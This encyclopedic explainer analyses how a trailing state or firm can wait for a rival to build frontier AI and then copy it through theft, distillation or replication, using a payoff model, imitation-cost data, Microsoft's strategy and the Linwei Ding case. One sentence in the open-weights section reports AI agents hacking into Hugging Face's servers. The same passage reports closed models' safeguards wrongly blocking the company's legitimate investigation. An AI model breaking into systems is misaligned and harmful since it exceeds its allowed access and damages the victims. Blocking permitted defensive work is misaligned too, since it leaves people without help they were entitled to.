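# Waiting for a rival to develop frontier AI and then copying it

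## What waiting and copying means

Waiting and copying is a strategy in which a state that trails in artificial intelligence (AI) waits for a rival to develop a new capability, then uses the rival's results to acquire it. The leader pays for the discovery and runs the risk of failure. The follower then steals the finished system, trains its own system on the outputs of the leader's system, or repeats the work once it knows that the work succeeds. In recent years the debate has mostly concerned the United States as leader and China as follower, though the roles can change from one capability to the next.

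Americans and Chinese both call this free-riding, but they use the term for different complaints. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, uses it for an offence against American companies, and wants Washington to punish Chinese laboratories that extract American trade secrets by fraud. Two years earlier, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, used it to criticise a habit of Chinese companies. He said that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding", in an interview that appears in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

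### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developers start with research, running many experiments, most of them small, to find out which designs, data and training methods work. They then do a large training run, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts text well. Further training makes the model useful, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successes. Finally, the company deploys the model, running it for customers who use it through a chat page or through an interface (an API) that lets their own software send questions and receive answers.

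A model's weights are its internal numbers. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the work that produced it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer lets others download, modify and deploy the weights, even if the training data and development process stay private. The best-known Chinese example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. By that September, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from one site alone, and developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

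AI developers spend most of their research money on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of the models it released, including their further training. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs took a 22.6% share at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for the year before.

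These proportions make copying attractive. If nine dollars in ten go on exploration, a competitor that learns which experiments succeeded could in principle avoid much of that spending, and copying makes sense when it saves more than the competitor loses by arriving late. The accounts of the two Chinese companies suggest that the savings are smaller than this reasoning implies. Both trailed the frontier, yet both spent more than three quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs doesn't prove much, because it rests largely on a guess about what one video model cost to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call three data points inconclusive.

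### Free-riding, and why a rival is different

Economists associate free-riding with goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that are impossible or too expensive to withhold from people who have not paid. A lighthouse meets both conditions. Its light is no dimmer for the second ship than for the first, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who refuses to contribute, so every captain has a reason to let the others pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a good can meet one condition without meeting the other. Anyone can take fish from the open sea, but each catch leaves fewer. A theatre can turn people away at the door, although one more spectator in an empty seat takes nothing from the others.

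The owner of a frontier AI model can keep rivals from getting some of what it has developed, but not all of it. It can keep people away from weights in a well-guarded data centre. Once it sells access, it can still refuse a customer, but it has a hard time controlling what a paying customer does with the answers. It can't stop competitors from learning on launch day that a method works.

Knowledge that passes in this way from those who paid for it to those who did not is called a spillover, and spillovers are not unique to AI. According to the University of Hawaii economics textbook *Public Goods*, perhaps a third to a half of the social benefit of new inventions spills over to others, and the inventor still earns a return. Ordinary invention therefore continues despite a good deal of free-riding.

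A passenger who boards a half-empty train without a ticket costs the railway at most a fare, and the train runs as before. A rival that copies a model may do more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the amount of a good left for others from the benefit they can still get from it, two ideas that the phrase "does not use the good up" conflates. Copying leaves the leader with all of its model's weights but may destroy much of the benefit of having them.

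Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that finds software flaws is worth 10 to the leader for repairing its own networks, whoever else has such a model, and another 15 while its rival has nothing comparable. When the rival copies the model, the leader loses the 15. It may also lose part of the 10 if the rival uses the copy to attack its networks. The railway had no value that depended on a rival lacking one. How much a leader loses therefore depends on the capability. Copying removes much of the value of a model that gives a military edge, but a model that speeds up vaccine design keeps most of its value when others have it too.

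Copying a rival also differs from the classical free-rider problem, which arises in a group whose members would all do better if everybody contributed. The usual remedies for that problem make people contribute. But unlike a railway, which wants its passengers to pay, the United States does not want China to pay its share of frontier development. Most of those in Washington who complain about free-riding would prefer China to stay behind. Between rivals, then, "free-riding" means only benefiting from an investment that someone else paid for.

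### Four things that public debate mixes

In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that he said had built their models on "theft". As evidence he cited traces of American models in Chinese ones, which suggest that the laboratories copied the American models' answers rather than stealing a file. The word "theft" matters because a follower can match a leader in at least four ways, which differ in what the follower gets from the leader and in whether anyone has done wrong.

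Theft in the plain sense means taking weights, code or research plans, either by breaking into a network or with an insider's help. A thief who gets the weights has the finished model and needs only the hardware to run it, while one who gets only the plans still has to train a model. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports at least one breach of a major AI company in which the intruder took proprietary data, and adds that others may have gone undetected. This is weak evidence that theft is widespread, though successful theft is also the way of copying least likely to leave a public record.

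In distillation, the follower puts questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the replies, without obtaining any of the leader's files. Strictly, the word covers only training on the full set of probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible output, which outsiders seldom see. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the looser use is inaccurate but has stuck. The technique is respectable in itself, and Fedasiuk stresses that every AI laboratory uses it, often to make a small, cheap version of its own large model. It becomes an offence, or at least a breach of contract, when the follower does it in violation of the leader's terms of use, typically through false accounts.

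In replication, the follower does its own training run after learning that a capability is possible and roughly how to achieve it. It may learn this without anyone breaking a rule, from published papers, open-weight models, gossip, or researchers who change employers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson recall how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. American and Chinese companies also learn from each other. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. As Liang told his interviewer, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

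In independent discovery, a laboratory develops a capability without taking anything from the rival that had it first. This isn't copying, but it can look the same from outside, because one laboratory has the capability some months after the other. The list includes it because followers also do original work. DeepSeek, for example, led in reducing the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. It devised a method that, according to an account in ChinaTalk, needs only 5 to 13% of the memory of the usual design.

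### A hard example

It is unclear whether a laboratory is copying a rival if it learns only that a method works and then develops the method itself. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that using more computing to answer a question would bring new abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but in the view of Arbel and Tokson, competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked on a large scale, and they directed their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

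DeepSeek published the method it used to train R1, which rewarded the model for reaching correct answers and let it develop its own ways of reasoning, without worked examples chosen by people. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, this stage cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Fedasiuk, a critic of Chinese copying, also credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

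Others said DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained on their outputs. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" for this, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details, and the evidence came from OpenAI, a competitor. DeepSeek, which also had a stake in the matter, told the referees of the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the base model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was there. Outsiders cannot check because the company has not released its training data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be entirely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the recipe suggest it is good enough without OpenAI's examples.

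That last point is the strongest evidence, because it comes from neither the accuser nor the accused. It shows that DeepSeek could have developed R1's reasoning without distillation, but doesn't prove that it did so. The evidence about the base model is less clear. The model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which could be a sign of deliberate distillation or just of training on web data that contained many ChatGPT answers. Denain and Wu find the same ambiguity in a Z.ai model that often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, and they give that evidence little weight.

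On this evidence, R1's reasoning is a case of replication, at the far end of the range. Readers of Google's transformer paper had a design to work from, while DeepSeek knew little more than that reasoning of this kind could be done. R1's reasoning still wasn't an independent discovery, because knowing that something is possible helps a lab a good deal in deciding where to use scarce compute. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown that it could be done. It also gives an example from biology. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Their program scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original.

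American companies also copy a breakthrough once a rival has shown it is possible. The same author has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is even roughly right, how quickly a laboratory can copy a breakthrough depends at least as much on its skill and compute as on its nationality.

### Who is waiting

Companies do most of the investing in frontier AI and most of the copying, but the strategic gain or loss falls on states, whose interests may differ from the companies'. An American company earns money by selling access to its model, and a distiller uses that access to collect the model's answers. If those answers end up strengthening China's armed forces, the harm does not appear in the company's accounts. Nvidia, which sells the chips, does not object to Chinese models. Its chief executive said in July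 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" use them where they are the better buy.

"China waits" can mean that the government has decided to let the Americans go first, or that Chinese companies, each for its own reasons, find it safer to follow. It can also misdescribe companies that are trying to lead and failing.

Much of what Chinese researchers report about themselves fits the picture of many separate choices. Liang said in 2024 that most Chinese companies are used to following, and he blamed a lack of confidence, not capital. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) records a January 2026 meeting in Beijing where Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, said that once somebody has proved a thing doable, Chinese teams can basically work it out within months. He thought few will bet on problems that may have no solution. Lin Junyang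 of Alibaba instead cited a shortage of compute, and a laboratory with none left for exploration will follow whether or not it has chosen to. He said American compute may exceed Chinese compute by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that serving customers already takes up most of what his side has.

Evidence of a government policy to wait is harder to find. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. State shareholders could tell companies to wait, but their ownership does not show that they have. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing weights, although the press was reporting that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. Liang told investors in 2026 that if DeepSeek failed the government "won't give [them]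 a cent". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of the meeting, advises against taking him literally. It gives two reasons: he was trying to persuade investors that he would look after their money, and the Communist Party can put pressure on a small company even if it does not fund it.

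## When copying pays better than developing

Whether a trailing side benefits from waiting depends on how much copying saves, how far behind the leader the copier finishes, and how much the copier loses for each month it is behind. A small game shows how these quantities combine. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not measurements of the United States or China.

### A game of two sides

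Two equally able sides each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop a capability or wait to copy it. Developing costs C. Copying costs kC, where k is less than 1, but the copier gets the capability L months after the leader. The capability is worth v a month to each side that has it and stays useful for T months, until something better replaces it. While only the leader has it, the leader gains an extra e a month and the other side loses d a month.

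The term e is the extra gain from being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention customers who find it costly to switch and early access to hardware, data and researchers when these are scarce. Between states, e and d would also include any military advantage the capability gives. If arriving late could mean lasting defeat, d has no upper limit, so no saving justifies waiting.

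The payoffs are as follows:

- If both develop, neither ever has the capability alone, and each gets vT - C.
- If only one develops, it gets vT + eL - C.
- Its copier has the capability for T - L months, goes without it for L months and pays the lower price, so it gets v(T - L) - dL - kC.
- If neither develops, each gets 0.

Suppose first that the rival develops. The other side then compares vT - C with v(T - L) - dL - kC. Removing vT from both and rearranging, copying beats developing when

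(1 - k)C > (v + d)L.

The left side is the money that copying saves. The right side is the loss from arriving late, since the copier forgoes v and suffers d for L months.

That condition doesn't settle which role a side would pick if it could choose. For that, the copier's payoff has to be set against the sole leader's, and copying comes out ahead when

(1 - k)C > (v + e + d)L.

This is harder to satisfy, because the copier also gives up the leader's extra gain e. The useful life T appears in neither condition, but it affects whether anyone develops at all, because a side that expects its rival to wait will develop only if vT + eL is at least C.

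Let C = 10, k = 0.3, v = e = d = 0.5 and T = 36. Copying saves 7. Each month of delay loses the copier 1 compared with developing alongside the rival, and 1.5 compared with leading alone. Copying therefore beats developing alongside the rival when L is under 7 months, and beats leading alone when L is under about 4.7 months.

| Copier's delay (L) | Useful life (T) | Each, if both develop | Sole leader | Its copier | Outcome |
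|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 36 months | 8 | 12.5 | 6 | Race |
| 6 months | 36 months | 8 | 11 | 9 | One copies, though leading is better |
| 4 months | 36 months | 8 | 10 | 11 | Waiting game |
| 4 months | 12 months | -4 | -2 | -1 | Nobody develops |

With a copying delay of nine months, developing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sides develop and each pays for the same discovery. At six months, each side would like to lead but would rather copy than develop in parallel. The first side to visibly commit to developing gets the better role. At four months, the copier does better than the leader, so each side hopes the other will go first.

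When the capability is useful for only 12 months, a lone developer loses 2, so nobody starts. A copier would also lose, but only 1, compared with 6 if it did nothing while the leader had sole use of the capability for the whole year.

The rule that nobody leads when vT + eL is below C has an exception. With a useful life of 11 months and a copying delay of eight, a lone developer loses 0.5, so neither side wants to start alone. But if each expects the other to develop, both will, because each loses 4.5 by developing and would lose 5.5 by copying. Two governments could therefore both develop frontier AI out of mutual suspicion, even though neither would want to if it trusted the other not to.

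### Races and waiting games

In a race, each side hurries to be first, while in a waiting game, which economists also call a war of attrition, each side delays to be second. Economists have studied the two together since at least Dasgupta's *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games* (1988).

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed what happens when two identical firms can choose when to invest and it is better to be first. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) summarise the result in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*. Each firm tries to invest before the other, which brings the first investment forward until the advantage of being first is gone and both firms end up equally well off. The same happens in the game when L is six months. The leader gets 11 and the copier 9, so either side would spend up to 2 more to be the leader,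 for example by starting while compute is still expensive. If the rival is willing to do the same, the leader ends up with 9, the same as the copier.

In 1987, Katz and Shapiro modeled competition between firms that differ from each other, where the second firm could license or imitate the first firm's invention. Being second could then be better, and the firms could end up either racing to invent or waiting for each other to go first.

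Billette de Villemeur and colleagues combine both results in one model. Two firms face a market that grows unpredictably, and each decides how large it must be before entering. The first entrant and the imitator pay different entry costs. The firms race to enter if imitation is expensive and wait if it is cheap. They are more likely to wait when demand is more uncertain. This condition fits frontier AI, where nobody knows beforehand what a new capability will be worth.

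In their model, the firms' combined payoff is highest when the cost of imitation makes leading and copying equally profitable. In the invented game, this happens at a delay of about 4.7 months, where leader and copier would each get 10.3. The firms lose value by waiting for each other if the delay is shorter, and by rushing to lead if it is longer.

To estimate the length of the wait, suppose that neither side can commit and that the capability goes out of date on a fixed calendar day, so each month of delay lowers a side's payoff by 0.5. With L at four months, a side that holds out until its rival gives in and starts developing gains 1, the difference between 11 and 10. In the standard solution to a war of attrition, the loss from waiting balances the expected gain when each side gives in at a rate of one chance in two per month, so one of them starts after about a month on average. If copying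 were instant and free, holding out would gain the full 10, and each side would give in at a rate of only one chance in twenty per month. Developing would no longer be worthwhile after 16 months, and the chance that nobody had started by then is about one in five. Waiting therefore delays a discovery only a little when the numbers are middling, and long delays require copying that is very cheap and very fast.

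### What imitation has cost in practice

The best-known measurements of k and of imitation time come from manufacturing. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covers 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Other firms had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers used detailed estimates by the innovating firms. They counted every cost of legally bringing an imitation to market, including research, prototypes, factories and the start of marketing.

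Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how, built up from related products, that no patent disclosed.

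Patents gave the innovators limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or about 30% for drugs. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to imitate, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

With Mansfield's averages, developing is the better choice in the game. With k at 0.65, copying saves only 3.5, so it is worthwhile only if the copier is less than three and a half months late. Suppose the leader takes a year from first research to launch and the copier begins on launch day. A copier that needs 70% of the leader's time arrives 8.4 months late, and the result is a race. If the cost and time ratios are both 40%, the copier saves 6 and arrives 4.8 months late. Copying is then better than parallel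 development, but leading is still better than copying. With the invented values of v, e and d, a waiting game arises only if copying is cheaper or faster than in either case.

Applying the figures directly to AI would be rash. The imitators in Mansfield's sample acted legally and spent much of their money on plants and sales, which an imitator has to pay for however much it learns from the innovator. Somebody who steals a model's weights skips nearly all the research. The spread in the figures does carry over, and it is large even within four established industries. Scherer (2015) notes that an imitator can spend much less than the first mover when knowledge spills over, but that the second company to develop a new airliner may need as much money and time as the first.

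The same company can face both situations. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues contrast ordinary drugs, which a competitor can copy cheaply when no patent prevents it, with vaccines. Vaccine makers work with living micro-organisms, and the hardest part is often production steps that nobody can infer from the finished product. A company that copies a vaccine must also run its own clinical trials. An AI company may likewise race to develop one capability but wait for a rival to develop another.

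### Microsoft's tight second place

In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was "to really play a very tight second". In the interview, which NBC San Diego published as *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models ‘3 or 6 months behind'* (2025), he argued that it is cheaper to build for particular uses after letting others go first. He said that building the world's best model first was very expensive and that the duplication was unnecessary. In the game's terms, he was claiming that (1 - k)C is large and (v + d)L is small.

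Microsoft was an unusual follower, though, because it helped fund the leader's work. It had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and ran OpenAI's models in its own products. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Microsoft had a similar feature in its Copilot assistant within weeks, so users of its products waited much less than three to six months.

Microsoft also had little choice. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks) on its own and had capped the computing it could use to train a model. In November 2025, after a new agreement had removed these limits, Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. He set up a team to work at what he now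 called the "absolute frontier", and said that getting fully onto that path would take several years.

The first results came in June 2026, when Microsoft announced seven models of its own. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that there are "no shortcuts to the frontier" and that Microsoft trains its reasoning models from scratch, without distilling anyone else's. In an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, he said the models matched the state of the art from a few months earlier. Microsoft had now paid for its own training to reach about the same position as it would have under the old policy.

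By the autumn Microsoft had trained a base model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that on the day of the announcement Suleyman told staff Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. If so, k was about 0.25 for that one step. But the tests were Microsoft's own, and the comparison drew on technical information about OpenAI's models that an ordinary rival does not have. Denain and Wu's estimates also show that the final run is a minor part of a frontier developer's spending on research compute.

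A month later Microsoft presented MAI Code 2, a programming model. InfoCity reports in *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) that in internal tests the model reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that it costs customers a twentieth as much. The low price is weak evidence of low development costs, since a company can build a smaller model or accept a thinner margin, but it does show what a company slightly behind the leader can offer customers. Suleyman argues in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that most tasks do not need the best general model.

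Microsoft has not entirely stopped following. Its licence to OpenAI's models and intellectual property runs until 2032, so it can copy while developing its own models. According to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*, Langford, a researcher who left after Microsoft merged his group into Suleyman's division, described the division's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He left unhappy, and Microsoft has not answered him publicly. If he is right, Microsoft now pays for its own training runs but is still replicating, because it leaves much of the search for new methods to others.

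The episode is weaker evidence for the benefits of being second than Suleyman's remarks of April 2025 suggest. Microsoft praised that position while a contract kept it from trying to be first. Within seven months, once it was free to choose, it was aiming for the frontier. A side in the game behaves the same way when L is six months, preferring to lead but copying if it must. A follower's stated reasons for following deserve little weight while it has no alternative, whether because of a contract or, as Lin Junyang said of Chinese laboratories, a shortage of compute.

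### Where the game is weakest

In the game, both sides can develop frontier AI. A follower that lacks the compute can only copy or go without, and copying is worthwhile for it whenever (v + d)(T - L) exceeds kC. With L at six months, the first quantity is 30 and the second is 3. Such a follower would copy at almost any cost and after almost any delay, so an observer can't infer from its copying whether it would choose to wait if it could lead.

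Neither side knows k or L when it has to decide. For a side that cares only about its average payoff, this matters less than it may seem, because the copier's payoff falls in a straight line as L grows. If L is equally likely to be 2 or 12 months, copying brings either 13 or 3, for an average of 8, the same as developing alongside the rival. But a government that could not tolerate being a year behind would still develop, and one with little money to lose might gamble on L being two months.

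Uncertainty about whether development will succeed changes the result more. The leader pays C before it knows whether the project will work, while the copier can wait and pay only after a success. Suppose that L is six months and that development fails half the time. A lone leader then earns 0.5 on average and its copier earns 4.5, so leading, which was the better role when success was certain, is now the worse one. In a model by Hoppe that Billette de Villemeur and colleagues describe, a low chance of success likewise leads firms into a war of attrition. Waiting is therefore most tempting when the research is riskiest. Yao Shunyu's remark that few in China will bet on problems that may have no solution fits this, though he was talking about attitudes, not calculating payoffs.

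The game also ends after one round, whereas new AI capabilities keep arriving with no obvious end. Askell and colleagues say AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead with no end point. They also warn that late movers sometimes do better than first movers, partly because they can use the front-runner's research for free.

Repeating the race over several generations can help either side. A laboratory that develops one generation gains experience that makes the next one cheaper. If that experience is worth slightly more than 1, about a tenth of C, two of the outcomes in the table change. At six months both sides develop, and at four months leading becomes better than copying. The copier can spend the 7 it saved on trying to lead the next round, but its success depends on whether a laggard can overtake the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition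 in Patent Races*, a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival give up when overtaking is impossible, while research in several stages allows overtaking and keeps the contest open.

Over many rounds, each side can also respond to what the other did earlier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. When the risk of a disaster that would ruin both is high enough, the leader may get some distance ahead and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. The model includes no copying and no direct cost of development, so the leader is not waiting for someone else's results. In practice, an outside observer could find it hard to tell whether a laboratory has paused because it hopes to copy a rival or because it is afraid of going further.

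The leader can also raise L by keeping a new capability to itself for some months before selling access, making the product harder to take apart, or cutting off a customer. Suleyman wrote in July 2026 that every business must now assume any model it depends on could disappear, which means planning for a sudden rise in L. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between having a capability and deploying it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

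In the invented game, each extra month of delay adds 0.5 to the leader's payoff and takes 1 from the copier's, so a leader should be willing to give up something for secrecy, but not to seek complete protection. The leader gets almost 11.5 when L is just under seven months, but only 8 when it is just over, because the rival then develops its own AI instead of copying. The economist Emeric Henry has modelled firms that invest in making their products hard to reverse-engineer. In his model, too, the innovator earns most with protection that is expensive but weak.

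Within one country, patents can discourage firms from waiting to copy each other. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar find in their model that patents encourage experimentation and reduce delay. No court can enforce a patent against an unwilling rival government, so a leading state has to rely more on secrecy and on control over access. If the follower lacks the compute to develop frontier AI itself, strong protection is also less risky for the leader, because the follower cannot respond by starting a race.

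## How a capability reaches a rival, and what cannot be copied

A leader that relies on secrecy has to guard against a rival learning from a product launch that a method works, reading in a paper how it works, hiring someone who has used it, stealing the internal documents, or stealing the finished model. Each generally gives the rival more than the one before. The main exception is a model with open weights, which its developer gives away whole.

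How much a rival can do with what it obtains depends on the skills and equipment it already has. In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that firms build this ability largely through their own research, which produces inventions and also teaches them to understand other people's. A follower that stopped doing research in order to wait would gradually lose the ability to copy. This may partly explain why MiniMax and Z.ai, though behind the frontier, use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. In AI, absorptive capacity also includes equipment, because a laboratory without chips can't test an idea, however well it understands it.

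### Learning that it works

OpenAI's o1 showed every other laboratory at the same time that reasoning models work on a large scale, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) attributes much of R1's success to distillation, but he notes that R1 appeared before most American companies had publicly matched o1. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, which wants Washington to act against Chinese copying, so he has no reason to flatter DeepSeek. Since all these companies had seen o1, the demonstration alone can't explain why DeepSeek was among the first to match it.

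No one can say what percentage of R1 was copied. What OpenAI's models contributed to the base model is still disputed, but DeepSeek seems to have developed the reasoning mostly on its own, pursuing a goal that OpenAI had identified.

That work required a large laboratory. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training the base model left out earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Once a rival has shown that an approach works, a follower avoids the risk of a dead end but still has to pay for nearly everything else. The knowledge doesn't go out of date, but it stops being an advantage once other followers have acted on it too.

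A launch also doesn't reveal every advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that anyone can notice that a model reasons, but a subtle change in training may leave no trace in the product. Even when a developer restricts access, however, rivals may still learn what a model can do. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to its Mythos model, which flagged more than 10,000 serious software flaws for them. Chinese laboratories outside that group could not train on the model's answers, but they could read that a model could find flaws on that scale.

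### Papers and open weights

A follower that reads a paper learns that something has been done and how to do it. It still has to write the software, collect the data and pay for the training run. The gain can last for years. The transformer, for example, is still the basis of language models nine years after Google published it. Google might not have kept it secret for long anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who thought an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

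Open weights transfer far more, because the user gets a working model and can run it without anyone's permission. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, made use of this after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers in 2026. Safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked part of it, so the company turned to open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

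Chinese companies now give away much of the AI that Americans use. In about three weeks of April 2026, Google released its open-weight Gemma 4, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek released V4. DeepSeek then settled on a price of about $0.87 per million tokens (short pieces of text) generated by V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Chinese open models as popular in the United States. Americans who use them benefit from training that Chinese companies paid for. This is free-riding in the sense used here, though the owners consent to it.

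The leading American laboratories gain less from the weights than their customers do. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, although it claims to beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. For a laboratory with a stronger model, the methods are more useful than the weights, especially methods for getting more out of fewer chips. The weights also date quickly because a downloaded model stays as it was at release, so anyone who relies on it needs the developer to keep publishing new ones.

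### People who change employers

Papers leave out much of what a laboratory knows, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working through a long training run. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they leave, and can also give it away by accident in conversation or at a conference. The experts in the RAND study rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for unsophisticated spies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, points out that an important secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

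Both countries have gained from this movement. Schneider and Mittelsteadt note in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, started in AI at a Chinese company's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. China also seems to worry about losing people. Mahmood cites a report that it made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports.

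Mahmood sees a threat in the many researchers at American companies who studied in China. He cites an estimate that about 38% of the top researchers at these companies did so. Because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, he concludes that these researchers have little choice if Beijing asks. The law does show that Beijing could put pressure on them, but not that many have passed anything on, and the only court case from the AI industry that he cites is Linwei Ding's. Thiergart wants much stricter security, but she argues that American laboratories cannot replace their foreign staff and should treat those who pass a new kind of vetting as an asset.

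A new employee's knowledge of a former employer's projects probably loses most of its value within months, because laboratories replace their models so often. Skill lasts longer, but researchers need chips and capable colleagues to use it. A researcher who was productive with a great deal of compute at OpenAI may achieve much less at a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers.

### The Linwei Ding case

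Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Meanwhile, a young Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. According to the indictment, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document said that the company had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

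In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means theft for the benefit of a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing in September he called it systematic and brazen, and gave Ding one day less than a year in prison, more than the usual range of zero to six months.

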